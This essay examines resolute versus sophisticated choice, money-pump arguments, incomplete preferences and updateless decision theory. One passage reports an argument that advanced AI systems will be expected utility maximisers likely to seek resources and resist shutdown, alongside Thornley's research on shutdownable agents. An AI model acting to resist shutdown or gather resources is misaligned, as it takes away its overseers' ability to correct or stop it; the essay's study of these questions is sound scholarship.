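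Suppose that two agents behave alike in every case, one because of a perfectly fitted penalty and the other because it is resolute. Offering them a pill that removes guilt may still reveal a difference. If k measures how bad the first agent will feel about breaking its word, it should take the pill once its partner has cooperated, break its word and keep the whole 10. (The partner should not cooperate if she knows about the pill.) The pill would not tempt the resolute agent, because avoiding guilt was not its reason for keeping its word. It also would not tempt an agent that cares about actually keeping its word. With k = 5 and c = 4, such an agent expects that if it took the pill it would break its word, saving 4 but doing something it counts as a loss of 5.

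The two agents still differ in their reasons. The agent with the penalty keeps its word because that is now what it most wants, so it is always maximising something. The resolute agent wants only what it wanted before the deal, and keeps its word because doing so is part of the plan that got it the partner's help. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* takes this difference further than McClennen did, arguing that his theory justifies resolve even when being resolute maximises nothing that the earlier or later self wants.

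In the dispute about separability, Hedden or Hammond can accept everything the agent with the penalty does, because it chooses what it likes best among the options ahead. If resolve is only a taste for keeping commitments, they have no reason to object to it, but people without the taste have no reason to be resolute.

### A preference about preferences

Some defenders of resolute choice hope to avoid this result by treating the attachment to plans as a second-order preference. A person can want a cigarette and also want not to act on that desire. Similarly, an agent might still prefer to break its word but have a second-order preference for being steadfast, and act on the latter.

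Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, attributes this approach to McClennen and objects that the extra level is unnecessary. Expected utility theory applies to an agent's overall preferences, which should already reflect everything it cares about. If breaking a promise would save the agent 4 and being steadfast is worth 5 to it, it prefers overall to keep the promise. The supposed conflict between levels is a conflict between two things the agent wants, and the second-order preference is just k. Steele and Stefánsson made the same point about resolute choice in general, and it seems right.

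Gustafsson then considers an agent with ordinary preferences over outcomes that include whether it kept to its plan. He accepts that such an agent would avoid some kinds of exploitation, but he thinks its preferences are irrational. By the time it has to act, its reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply, and in his view, having decided on something is not itself a reason to do it. He adds that if the agent leaves out the fact that it adopted the plan, it will find that it preferred the act that departs from the plan even when it was making the plan.

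The second part of this argument fits the toxin puzzle well, because the person would always have liked best to get the million and pour the toxin away. It fits the lottery less well, because before the draw the agent did prefer a future in which it gambled at the node to one in which it took the money. Gustafsson can still say that this preference depended on 66 losing tickets that the official has now ruled out.

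Gustafsson applies the same reasoning to an agent that hates being exploited. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They start with A, swap it for C and then swap C for B. A trader then offers to sell A back to them for a dollar. This is a money pump, a series of offers that each look acceptable but together leave the person worse off than if they had refused them all. Someone who hates being exploited might keep B, even though they would rather have A and a dollar less. Gustafsson asks why they should care now that they could once have had A for nothing. That opportunity has gone, whatever they do, so it is a sunk cost. He thinks it is irrational to pay for something one could keep for free, but not necessarily once that option has gone.

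### Sunk costs

Nozick disagreed with economists' usual advice to ignore sunk costs, which are costs that cannot be recovered. His example resembles a small resolution. Someone knows that they enjoy the theatre but rarely feel like going out when the evening comes, so they buy tickets in advance, even though seats will still be available on the night. Suppose that, when the evening comes, staying at home seems better by 5 units of utility, but wasting the ticket would bother them by 8. Someone who ignored sunk costs would stay at home, but this person goes and is glad afterwards that they did.

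Nozick imagined a pill that would stop people from honouring sunk costs. He thought they might do well to refuse it, because the pill would take away one way of resisting temptation. Whether they should take it depends on how often honouring sunk costs helps them, how often it keeps them in failing projects, and how much is at stake each time.

An economist can answer that a perfectly rational theatregoer would not need the trick, and that the tendency is one flaw that happens to correct another. Nozick accepted that this could be so, but he did not think it covered every case. Even someone with no other weakness may benefit from being known to stick to their projects under pressure, since others then have less reason to threaten them. Gustafsson can grant all of this, because a tendency may be worth having without making the acts it produces rational, as Parfit said of the drugged man in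 the robbery.

Nozick also reports that the philosopher Susan Hurley asked whether people can expect to honour a sunk cost if their only reason for sinking it was to make themselves honour it later. The theatregoer needed a ticket anyway, but someone who burned $50 just to strengthen a resolution might find, when tempted, that having burned the money does not motivate them to keep the resolution.

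### Whether integrity is worth wanting

The simplest reply to Gustafsson is that expected utility theory sets no limits on what people can value, so it allows a preference for keeping one's word just as it allows a preference for tea. Gustafsson accepts that his restriction on what people may rationally prefer departs from a purely formal approach. But he has a reason to want some restriction, because without one the theory is open to the charge of emptiness.

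He does not object to every concern with the past, since he thinks the mother in Machina's example can rationally care whether a child got the treat fairly. So the disagreement is about whether keeping a commitment can matter the way fairness does.

Nozick gives two reasons to think that it can. People treat their past commitments to others, and their years of work on a project, as relevant even when their reputation is not at stake. Their projects and principles also partly define who they are and give their lives some unity. One can add that what a person does now may change what past events amounted to, although it cannot change what happened. A novelist's first three years of work become the start of a novel if she finishes the book and an abandoned draft if she gives up.

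These reasons are strongest for promises. Gustafsson objects that the reasons for a plan have gone by the time the agent acts on it. The farmer has indeed lost his reason for *making* the promise, since his neighbour has already helped him. But he still gave her his word, and she spent a day in his fields because she relied on it. A person can care about that without caring about plans as such.

They also have some force for projects that take up much of a life, but very little for the lottery agent, which formed its plan an hour ago and told nobody. An agent that minds abandoning even this plan violates no axiom of expected utility theory. But its preference seems to be the kind Gustafsson criticises, a concern for a past decision as such, and calling it integrity does not make it more appealing.

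### Choosing to have the penalty

An agent with no penalty for breaking its word would often do better with one. In the worked case with c = 4, it gets 0 without the penalty and would get 6 with a penalty of k = 5 that its partner could detect. It should therefore be willing to give up anything less than 6 to acquire the penalty. It would never incur the penalty, because it would keep its word.

Judged by the aims it starts with, the agent should choose a penalty k that exceeds the costs a partner might worry about but is small enough that the agent would break its word if keeping it became disastrous. To get the deal at c = 7, k must be more than 7. A much larger k would be just as good if nothing unexpected happened. But suppose the agent makes the deal expecting a cost of 4, and after the partner has cooperated the cost turns out to be 14. The agent breaks its word if k = 5, but if k =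 15 it keeps its word and ends up at −4, worse off than if it had never made the deal.

Parfit (2001) describes a man who has become firmly disposed to ignore threats, a disposition that once saved his life. Somebody now threatens to blow him to pieces unless he hands over a coconut. Parfit argues that Gauthier's view requires the man to refuse and die, because he has gained more from the disposition than he will now lose. Parfit grants that such a view has some appeal for promises, where people may have gained from being trustworthy. If the man has instead come to hate giving in to threats more than he fears death, his refusal is rational under expected utility theory. An objector would then have to argue that he should not have kept that preference.

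Gauthier had a low opinion of changing one's payoffs. He acknowledged that a farmer who placed enough value on keeping his word would do better than the farmer in his story. But he called it a dodge to alter the situation so that helping the neighbour becomes the best act, and he expected this to be almost always more burdensome than his own solution, a simple sincere assurance. His objection is fair for someone who would have to pay a hypnotist to change their payoffs. But someone who already dislikes breaking promises can give the assurance with no extra burden and without accepting a new theory of rationality.

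It is also unclear whether people can acquire a dislike of breaking commitments merely because it would be useful. Nozick doubted that someone who valued a principle only for its power to reassure others would reassure them much. If a business partner said he had adopted honesty because it attracts investors, an investor would wonder what he might do if offered enough money. She would want him to believe that honesty was right, and to keep believing it when someone argued against it. Nozick noted that believing a principle to be correct could be useful even if the idea of a correct principle made no sense, and that evolution might therefore have favoured such beliefs.

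MacIntosh imagines fully rational agents whose desires change whenever the change is useful. They would in effect acquire a fitted k, but a partner would still have to be able to see it. Nozick observed that the more closely a principle responds to the details of a situation, the harder it is for other people to check whether someone is following it. He cites an argument that accounting firms audit companies by set rules, even where other methods would reveal more, because outsiders can check whether the rules were followed. This favours a blunt dislike of breaking promises over a finely fitted one. A partner can learn from a few past dealings whether someone keeps promises when doing so means giving up 4. If the penalty depended on what he would have had without the deal, she would need to know that too, and he could lie to her about it.

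## Whether resolve blocks money-pump arguments

In the two-stage lottery, a sophisticated chooser with Allais preferences may pay an official $5 to force it to take a gamble it could have taken for free. Defenders of expected utility theory use losses like this to argue that such preferences are irrational. A resolute agent seems to undermine the argument, because it has the same preferences but avoids the loss. Gustafsson replies that resolute choice looks implausible once someone spells out how it is supposed to work.

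### A pump that works against foresight

In one of Gustafsson's examples, which goes back to the 1950s, an academic has a contract for a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The academic prefers this job to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because each step up in rank is worth more to them than $500. But they prefer the assistant professorship to the full one, because $1,000 is too much to give up. A dean lets them swap full for assistant, assistant for associate and associate for full, and takes a $20 bribe each time. The academic ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

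An academic who knows the dean's plan can avoid this. They foresee that they would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would return them to their original job, minus the bribes. They prefer the assistant professorship to that, so they make the first swap and stop.

But foresight does not always help. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz describes an exploiter who keeps making offers even after the agent has turned some down, and who can profit from an agent that reasons backwards from the last offer. Gustafsson points out a weakness in pumps with repeated offers, which assume that the agent would still trust itself to choose rationally after making an irrational choice. His Upfront Money Pump does not need this assumption. In it, the dean makes up to three offers and stops as soon as the academic accepts one.

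| Offer | If the academic accepts | If the academic refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | Full professorship, less $20 | Hears the second offer |
| Second | Associate professorship | Hears the third offer |
| Third | Assistant professorship | Full professorship, at no cost |

At the third offer, the academic would take the assistant professorship. The second offer therefore amounts to a choice between the associate and assistant professorships, and they would take the associate professorship. So the first offer amounts to a choice between the full professorship less $20 and the associate professorship. They prefer the full professorship less $20, so they pay the dean $20 for a job they could have kept by refusing all three offers. With a longer series of offers, Gustafsson can raise the loss to more than $1 million, if small sums never reverse the academic's preferences.

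Gustafsson accepts that paying the $20 is a sensible choice for someone with these preferences. He blames the preferences, and his argument against them depends on three principles:

- A rational agent that knows what offers are coming does not pay for something it could keep for free.
- If certain preferences would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, even if the agent never meets such a dean.
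- Separability holds, so an earlier plan makes no difference to what is rational now.

Resolute choosers reject separability.

### Pumps for people who dislike risk

The lottery in which the agent is offered a way to bind herself is an example of Gustafsson's money pump for preferences that violate Independence. The pump works because the agent expects to take the $2,400 when she reaches the choice node.

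Not everyone with Allais preferences would do that. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows Allais preferences too. It starts with a prospect's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. A cautious agent gives most chances less weight than their probability. Suppose an agent that values money in proportion to its amount gives a chance p the weight p^1.3, so that an even chance counts as about 41%. It then values the lottery's options as follows:

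| | Safe | Risky |
|---|---|---|
| First tree, at the start | $590 | $592 |
| Second tree, at the start | $2,400 | $2,393 |
| Either tree, at the choice node | $2,400 | $2,405 |

In the first tree, this agent plans to gamble and does. In the second tree, it wants the guaranteed $2,400 but foresees that it will gamble when it reaches the node. If the official offers to remove the gamble for $5, the agent accepts and gets $2,395 whatever ticket comes up. It could have had $2,400 for certain by refusing the offer and then declining to gamble.

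The philosopher R. A. Briggs raised this kind of objection to Buchak's theory in 2015. Preferences that the theory permits can lead an agent to follow a plan that turns out worse than another available plan, whatever happens. Buchak replied that the preferences are still rational, though she accepted that they have drawbacks. A resolute agent could avoid following the worse plan, but only by taking the $2,400 at the node when it would rather gamble.

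Gustafsson also has a pump that works whichever option the agent prefers at the node. An official tosses a coin. On heads the agent gets the safe plan's prospect from the first tree, and on tails the risky plan's prospect from the second. After the toss, the official offers, for $2, to swap the agent's prospect for the other one in the same tree. An agent with strong enough Allais preferences will pay for the swap whichever way the coin lands. But before the toss, swapping in both cases gives it the same chances as never swapping: 50% for $2,400, 16.5% for $2,500 and 33.5% for nothing. Since it foresees that it will spend $2 without improving these chances, it should be glad to pay $1 now to make the swaps impossible. It then has $1 less than if it had refused to trade.

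### Six ways to be resolute

A resolute academic can avoid the dean's money pump by choosing a plan and keeping to it, but only if they find some plan acceptable. None of the three jobs beats both of the others. Rabinowicz calls a cycle of preferences benign if the agent can still judge some of the options worth choosing when all of them are available, and vicious if it can't. One rule that Gustafsson considers excludes an option only if another option beats both it and everything it beats. This rule excludes the full professorship less $20 but none of the three jobs, so a resolute academic who follows it will never pay the dean. But if the cycle is vicious, they have no acceptable plan to commit to.

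Suppose the academic decides to keep the full professorship. They willingly refuse the first two offers, because they would rather keep their job for free than pay $20 for it or become an associate professor. The third offer is harder to refuse, because they prefer the assistant professorship to their current job. Gustafsson finds six accounts of how a resolute agent manages to stick to the plan at such a point.

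| Approach | What happens once the agent has adopted a plan |
|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | It follows the plan even if it prefers not to |
| Revision | It changes its preferences and now prefers to follow the plan |
| Constraint | It can no longer depart from the plan |
| Second-order | It keeps its ordinary preferences but has a further preference for being steadfast |
| Fine-grained | It counts keeping to the plan as part of the outcome, and values it |
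| Conservative | It follows the plan unless it prefers not to |

The second-order and fine-grained approaches both make steadfastness something the agent wants, and Gustafsson thinks wanting steadfastness for its own sake is irrational.

Like Steele and Stefánsson, Gustafsson rejects the counter-preferential approach because an agent's preferences already cover everything it cares about. A defender might answer, as Gauthier would, that the academic who keeps to the plan does better than if they had never adopted it, since they would then have paid $20. Gustafsson grants that this is a good reason to adopt the plan. But at the third offer, the alternative to keeping to the plan is having the assistant professorship, which the academic prefers. Paying $20 is no longer the alternative.

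The academic's position is harder to defend than the lottery agent's, because the lottery agent preferred its plan before the draw. The academic never preferred keeping the full professorship to ending up with the assistant one, even when making the plan. Whichever job they choose, they have to act against their preferences once. If they aim for the assistant professorship, they have to turn down the associate one, which they prefer, at the second offer. If they aim for the associate professorship, they have to refuse to pay $20 at the first offer when they would rather pay.

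On the revision approach, which Gustafsson attributes to McClennen, the academic no longer wants the assistant professorship by the time the dean offers it. Gustafsson answers that an agent who has to change its preferences to avoid losing money has learned the argument's lesson. He writes that "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments", so evidence that real people don't let anyone pump them indefinitely doesn't worry him.

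This reply is strongest if the change lasts. But McClennen's agent might change its preferences only while carrying out a plan, then return to its old ones. The academic could turn down the dean and still choose the assistant professorship next year if another university offered them a choice between only that job and a full professorship. They would then have kept the preferences that Gustafsson wanted to show were irrational, except in situations where those preferences do harm.

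The constraint approach is the least plausible of the four that do not depend on valuing steadfastness. Someone who has decided to refuse the third offer can normally still accept it. If deciding did remove the option, the decision would work like the rope that ties Ulysses to the mast.

### Whether a resolution belongs in the tree

Gustafsson has another objection to the revision and constraint approaches. A decision tree should show every choice the agent has. If the academic can change their preferences by resolving to refuse all three offers, they can refuse the first offer in two ways, with or without making that resolution. But the original tree has only one branch for refusing it, so an agent who escapes by resolving faces a different tree.

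Gustafsson can put the extra branch into the tree and then attach a cost to it. Suppose resolving costs the academic the equivalent of $50. At the first offer, they now have three options:

- pay the dean and keep the full professorship, less $20;
- refuse without resolving, and end up with the associate professorship; or
- refuse and resolve, and keep the full professorship, less $50.

They prefer the first option and pay the dean. Few deans could charge someone for a purely mental decision, but making one could have other drawbacks, such as taking a great deal of effort. Gustafsson also needs only one possible situation in which resolving has a drawback.

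Rabinowicz argues that resolving to follow a plan does not add a branch to the decision tree. It would if choosing the plan and carrying it out were a single decision, but a resolute agent "is not a robot" and must decide again at each node whether to follow the plan. The original tree already includes these decisions, so the resolute agent faces the same problem as any other agent.

Which of them is right depends on what resolving involves. If it changes the academic's preferences, something besides the refusal happens at the first node, and Gustafsson can legitimately add it to the tree and ask what the academic loses by it. If it only means refusing three times, there is nothing to add to the tree. Against the counter-preferential approach, Gustafsson relies instead on the claim that acting against one's preferences is irrational. An agent with incomplete preferences may be able to avoid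 both objections.

### Plans that require no sacrifice

The person in Hedden's example has incomplete preferences. They could not rank a scuba trip against a safari, even with $50 added to either one. Philosophers call this a preferential gap. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) gives a similar example, in which someone cannot rank a Fabergé egg against their long-lost wedding album, even with an extra dollar added to one of them.

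John Broome used the biblical story of Abraham to show how gaps in a person's preferences can cause trouble over time. God tells Abraham to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him. Suppose that obeying God and saving Isaac are such different goods that Abraham cannot rank them. Then he makes no mistake by setting out for the mountain. At the foot of the mountain he still can't rank them, so turning back also seems permissible. But by now he has destroyed Isaac's trust in him, so turning back is worse than never having left home.

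The owner of the egg can make a similar mistake by swapping it for the album, and then paying $1 to swap the album back for the egg. Nothing forces them to make either swap, so an exploiter could not count on getting the dollar. But each swap seems permissible, and together they leave the owner worse off for no reason.

Here the conservative approach is enough. If Abraham decided at home to obey God, he goes on up the mountain, because he does not prefer to turn back. He never has to act against a preference or change one. (This is no argument for the sacrifice, since a plan to stay at home would have served him just as well.)

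Gustafsson thinks Abraham's mistake came earlier, when he set out. By separability, turning back at the foot of the mountain is not irrational. Setting out and then turning back is irrational as a whole, so setting out must be the irrational part. Gustafsson derives a rule of precaution from cases like this. An agent should not give up an option for a later choice that might leave it with a worse version of the same option, unless it would prefer the alternative available at that point. By this rule, Abraham should stay at home, and the owner of the egg should keep it.

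The rule protects agents from the simple pump but exposes them to another, the Precaution Money Pump. The owner starts with the egg, and the exploiter makes up to four offers, stopping when the owner accepts one.

| Offer | If the owner accepts | If the owner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | The egg, less $1 | Hears the second offer |
| Second | The egg, less $2 | Hears the third offer |
| Third | The album | Hears the fourth offer |
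| Fourth | The album, less $1 | The egg |

At the fourth offer the owner has no preference, so they might take the album less $1. That would be worse than the album, and going on could not get them anything better than the album, so they should accept the third offer as a precaution. At the second offer they are therefore choosing between the egg less $2 and the album, and might take either. At the first offer they can have the egg less $1. If they go on, they might end up with the egg less $2, and they cannot get anything they prefer to the egg less $1. So they accept the first offer and pay $1 for an egg they already own.

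An owner who planned to refuse every offer and follows the conservative approach keeps the egg for free. Gustafsson objects that the owner has no reason to refuse the fourth offer. When they made the plan, they did not prefer the egg to the album less $1. They ruled out the album less $1 only because they could have had the album itself, and by the fourth offer they no longer can.

But the owner doesn't need a reason to refuse the fourth offer, as long as refusing is permissible and they can predict that they will refuse. An owner who knows they always keep to their plans in such cases has no obvious reason to pay $1 as a precaution. Gustafsson holds that the rule applies even to someone who is certain what they will choose, because what is rational now cannot depend on what the agent will in fact do later. But his principle allows what is rational now to depend on what the agent now *believes*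 they will do, and the owner's belief seems to make the precaution pointless. Gustafsson notes that Rabinowicz, whose 1995 work he cites for the conservative approach, stressed that agents can rationally expect to follow that approach. It is less clear whether Rabinowicz also thought they must follow it.

### Remembering what one turned down

Some AI researchers care about incomplete preferences because of an argument about what advanced AI will be like. Its first premise is that an agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow dominated plans, which are worse than some available alternative in one respect and better in none. Its second premise is that sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow such plans, and its conclusion is that these systems will be expected utility maximisers. Some researchers add that such systems would probably seek resources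 and resist attempts to shut them down.

Thornley argues that no theorem supports the first step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about dominated plans. Money-pump arguments are, but they depend on assumptions that may be false. Completeness is especially important because Gustafsson's overall defence of the other axioms relies on it.

Thornley suggests that an agent with incomplete preferences could follow a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After swapping the egg for the album, it would refuse to swap the album for the egg less $1. In the Precaution Money Pump, it can refuse every offer, because once it has turned down the album, it will not take the album less $1.

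Thornley also proves that the policy never requires the agent to act against a preference, if its preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own choices. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. It would have turned down A only if at least one of them was not worse than A. Now suppose the policy rules out B because B is worse than A, but the agent prefers B to C. By transitivity, C is also worse than A, so the agent would not have turned down A in the first place.

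The proof does not cover the academic, whose preferences are not transitive. Once they have turned down the associate professorship, the policy forbids the assistant one because they like it less than the associate one. They have to keep the full professorship, although they would rather swap it for the assistant one. So the policy protects them from the dean only by making them act against a preference.

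An agent can avoid worse versions of past options and still follow a dominated plan. Suppose the owner of the egg can swap it for the album and then swap the album for the egg plus $1. An agent that trades only for something it strictly prefers would keep the egg and miss the extra dollar. Under the Caprice Rule, Thornley's fuller version of the policy, the agent compares whole sequences of trades. It must avoid any sequence whose result is worse than that of another available sequence, and may choose freely among the rest. In this example, it can end up with the album or the egg plus $1, but not the egg alone.

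In an online exchange after Thornley's post appeared, Gustafsson identified the policy as the conservative approach and repeated his objection that having once had the egg gives the agent no reason to refuse to trade the album for the egg less $1. He added that wanting to avoid money pumps cannot by itself support the policy, because an agent could also avoid them by completing its preferences.

Thornley answered that Gustafsson was addressing a different claim. Gustafsson wants to show that rational agents *must* have complete preferences, while the argument about AI requires that advanced systems actually *have* them. Even if an AI system had no reason to refuse the egg less $1, it might still be disposed to refuse it. Gustafsson saw no reason why looking only ahead should be less plausible for artificial agents than for others. But Thornley's answer seems right about whether we can predict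 that advanced systems will have complete preferences. If an agent can avoid dominated plans without completing its preferences, avoiding them does not show that it has completed them.

However, the policy may gradually make the agent behave as if its preferences were complete, because each time the agent turns something down, it rules out more of its later options. Thornley accepted that the agent would behave this way once it had turned down a wide enough range of options, but thought that it might take a very long time to reach that point, or never reach it.

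His proposal for building AI systems that let people shut them down relies on preferential gaps, so he has a practical reason to want the gaps to last. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that gaps lead agents to follow dominated plans. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* presents theorems meant to show that this is false.

### Whether rationality requires resolve

Rabinowicz agrees with McClennen that resolve can protect an agent from money pumps, but he does not think rationality requires it. People differ in how much they can control their later decisions, and they usually have more control over an afternoon than over a year. This ability is worth having, and people can train it. But the rational choice now depends on a person's present beliefs and values, including beliefs about how much they can control their later choices, so someone with little control can still make the right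 decision each time.

He therefore recommends wise choice, in which an agent picks the best of the plans it would carry out if it adopted them. The doctor who tossed a coin between Beth and George chose this way. A resolute agent can carry out more plans than other agents can, but an agent with less self-control can choose just as wisely from fewer plans.

Rabinowicz also doubts that being open to exploitation proves that someone is irrational. Suppose a person expects their judgement to be poor this evening. They think there is a 1/5 chance that by then they will be only 50% confident of some hypothesis, and that if so, the true chance will be 75%. A bookmaker sells them two bets that they now consider fair:

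- For $1, they get $5 if their confidence does fall to 50%.
- For $15, they get $20 if their confidence falls and the hypothesis is true. The bookmaker refunds the $15 if their confidence doesn't fall.

If their confidence does not fall, they lose $1. If it does, they make $4 on the first bet, but by then they think $10 is a fair price for the second and sell it back to the bookmaker at a $5 loss, so they still lose $1 overall. Foreseeing this may not prevent the loss if the bookmaker is sure to make the evening offer regardless and adds a small reward to each bet. Yet it can be reasonable to expect one's judgement to get worse.

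Rabinowicz admits that someone with cyclic preferences is in a different position, since they do not expect their judgement to get worse. So he compares an agent at different times to a married couple who share their possessions but trade separately. The wife prefers Y to X and X to Z, while her husband prefers Z to Y. A trader can charge the wife to swap X for Y, then the husband to swap Y for Z, then the wife to swap Z for X. The couple end up with X again and less money, although neither has cyclic preferences or made a mistake. They would benefit from coordinating their trades, but Rabinowicz thinks that failing to do so does not make either of them irrational.

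The comparison suits Parfit's young Russian nobleman better than it suits the academic. The nobleman's present values conflict with his later ones, but his values may be consistent at each age. The academic has the whole cycle of preferences every time the dean makes an offer. If those preferences are irrational, they are irrational at each of those moments, so Gustafsson can accept that rationality concerns single moments and still argue that the academic is irrational.

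## Whether an actual earlier commitment is needed

If resolve is a commitment, McClennen's theory gives a reason to gamble in the two-stage lottery only to someone who planned to gamble. But according to Adrian Piper's chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen accepts in a note that an agent could also be guided by what it *would* have resolved to do if it had considered the matter earlier. Piper thinks this follows once resolve no longer depends on maximising utility. Resolve then resembles what Kant would call a law of rationality, and it applies even to someone who entered the lottery without a plan.

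The practical argument for resolve gives this extension some support. By the made-up rule from earlier, entering the lottery is worth $9 more to someone who will gamble at the node than to someone who will take the sure money. The difference is the same whether the gambler is keeping a plan or has a habit of asking which plan would have been best. Other arguments for resolve do not carry over so easily. If plans matter because they hold a life together, as Bratman thinks, or because it is bad to go back on one's word, then a plan that nobody made does not matter in either way.

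### Choosing a policy from earlier beliefs

Updateless decision theory goes further and makes hypothetical commitment the standard for every choice. Wei Dai proposed it on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long discussed decision theory and AI. The theory tells an agent to choose a policy, which assigns an act to everything the agent might observe, and to judge policies by the beliefs it started with. If P(w) is the prior probability of a possible world w, and u(π, w) is the utility that policy π yields there, the agent looks for the policy with the highest value of

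P(w₁)·u(π, w₁) + P(w₂)·u(π, w₂) + …

It then takes the act that policy assigns to its observations. An ordinary expected utility maximiser instead revises its probabilities and then picks the best act.

An updateless agent can still learn. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), Will MacAskill imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones but, after tasting both, prefers hummus. He objects that judging by prior beliefs would make this person order avocado. Abram Demski, a researcher who works on updateless theories, replied in a comment that even by the prior beliefs, the best policy is to order whichever sandwich one turns out to prefer.

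In most decisions, updateless and ordinary agents choose alike, because what happens on one branch of the tree does not depend on what the agent would do on another. The best policy is then to take the best act on each branch. Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* illustrates the exception with counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she asks the agent for $100. On tails, she gives it $1,000 only if she predicted that it would have paid on heads.

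Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After heads, paying just loses $100. An agent that updates on the result refuses, while an updateless agent pays. In the two-stage lottery, an expected utility maximiser never has this conflict, because the terms for the other 66 tickets cancel. Here the tails term doesn't cancel, since the payment on tails depends on what the agent would do on heads.

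In Dai's first version of the theory, an agent chose acts one at a time. He later changed it so that the agent chooses a whole policy. Suppose someone shows an agent the result of a coin toss and offers it $10 or $20, but pays nothing if it would have chosen a different amount after the other result. An agent that chooses one act at a time and expects that it would choose $10 after tails does best to choose $10 after heads. The same holds with heads and tails swapped, so the agent can end up with only $10. An agent that compares whole policies chooses $20 whichever way the coin lands.

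A resolute chooser makes a plan and later keeps to it, but an updateless agent may never have known the rules before learning the result of the coin flip. It may first hear of the coin when the predictor asks for $100, and only then work out which policy would have been best.

In the comments on Soto's post, Dai used the same case against sophisticated choice. A sophisticated chooser is dynamically consistent, because it never plans to pay. But if it could rebuild itself before the toss, it would become an agent that pays, so it does not seem to endorse its own way of choosing. Another commenter replied that this might depend on how one interprets sophisticated and resolute choice. Defenders of sophisticated choice have always accepted that their agent would like to be bound, so Dai's point counts against their view only if a rational agent must endorse its own way of choosing.

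### The driver in the desert

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver will give a stranded traveller a lift only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay on reaching the city. The price is $1,000 in Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026). Suppose the driver's prediction is correct 99% of the time, whether or not the traveller would pay, and the traveller values his life at $1 million. His prospects in the desert are then worth 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010 if he would pay, and 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 if he would not. Once he is in the city, paying costs him $1,000 and gets him nothing.

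A sophisticated traveller foresees that he would not pay. He would sign almost any contract that forced him to pay, but if the driver has none to offer, she will probably leave him there. A resolute traveller can resolve to pay while he is still in the desert, before the driver decides. She sees that he means it, and he later pays. An updateless traveller also pays, whether or not he resolved to.

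To tell the last two apart, suppose the traveller was unconscious when the driver found him, but she knew him well enough to predict whether he would pay. He wakes up in the city, where she tells him what happened and asks for $1,000. If only actual resolutions count, he can keep his money, because he never made one. An updateless traveller pays, because most people who wake up in the city would pay.

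Gauthier's test could also be adapted to this case, since being alive and $1,000 poorer is much better than being dead. But Gauthier applies the test to commitments people have made. The unconscious traveller gave no assurance, so extending the test to him needs a further argument.

### Two transparent boxes

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) discusses Newcomb's problem at length. In this problem, an agent can take the first of two boxes or take both. A nearly perfect predictor has put $1 million in the first box if she predicted that the agent would take it alone, and nothing if she predicted that the agent would take both. The second box always contains $1,000. In Transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes. Suppose the predictor filled the first box only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 after seeing the million. The agent learns all this on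 walking into the room, and sees the million in the first box.

A sophisticated agent takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000. Schwarz defends this as the rational choice, although people who choose this way usually find the first box empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, and everyone takes the $1,000 when the first box is empty, the two policies compare as follows:

| Policy on seeing the million | Predictor is right (99%) | Predictor is wrong (1%) | Average |
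|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the first box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

An updateless agent therefore leaves the $1,000. A resolute agent had not heard of the boxes before the predictor filled them, so it has no plan to follow. It leaves the $1,000 only if a resolution it would have made, had it considered the problem earlier, counts as a commitment.

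Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, says it is uncontroversial that people who know about the boxes before the prediction should bind themselves to take one, if they can. In his view, they would then be carrying out the plan automatically, not deciding to take one box. People who don't know what is coming would have to bind themselves in advance to take one box in any such problem they might meet. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn recommends this.

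Schwarz doubts that being a one-boxer pays. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts a million dollars in a closed box only if she thinks the agent would take *both* boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Taking both boxes is best for everyone in the Revenge, but doing so gets one-boxers $1,000 and two-boxers $1,001,000. If the predictor and the demon never err and an agent is equally likely to meet either, being a two-boxer is worth $500 more on average. If the original problem is even slightly more common, being a one-boxer is better.

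One of Schwarz's readers answered that it is far more common, because people constantly judge character to decide whom to trust, and hardly anyone rewards those who would betray them. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity, fairness and reputation, so their dealings may be less like Newcomb's problem than they look. An updateless agent faces the same empirical question, because the best policy for the boxes depends on which predictors it thought it might meet.

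Whether hypothetical commitments favor taking one box also depends on how the predictor works. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She would have given a Scot the million even if he had committed beforehand to taking both boxes, so even someone who follows hypothetical commitments should take both. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory, because the original appeal of taking one box didn't seem to depend on the predictor's method. A defender can reply that commitments are worth making only when they affect the outcome.

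Meacham rejects a defence of two-boxers that accepts that they do badly. The defence relies on the principle that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Two-boxers who could bind themselves before the prediction would get the million, so on this principle their bad result shows only that they lack a useful ability. Meacham compares the principle to an earlier attempt to excuse decision theories by appealing to agents' ability to randomise.

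### The bomb

MacAskill makes his strongest case against hypothetical commitments in criticizing functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed functional decision theory, under which agents should choose as if they were deciding what their decision procedure does wherever it runs, including inside a predictor's model of them.

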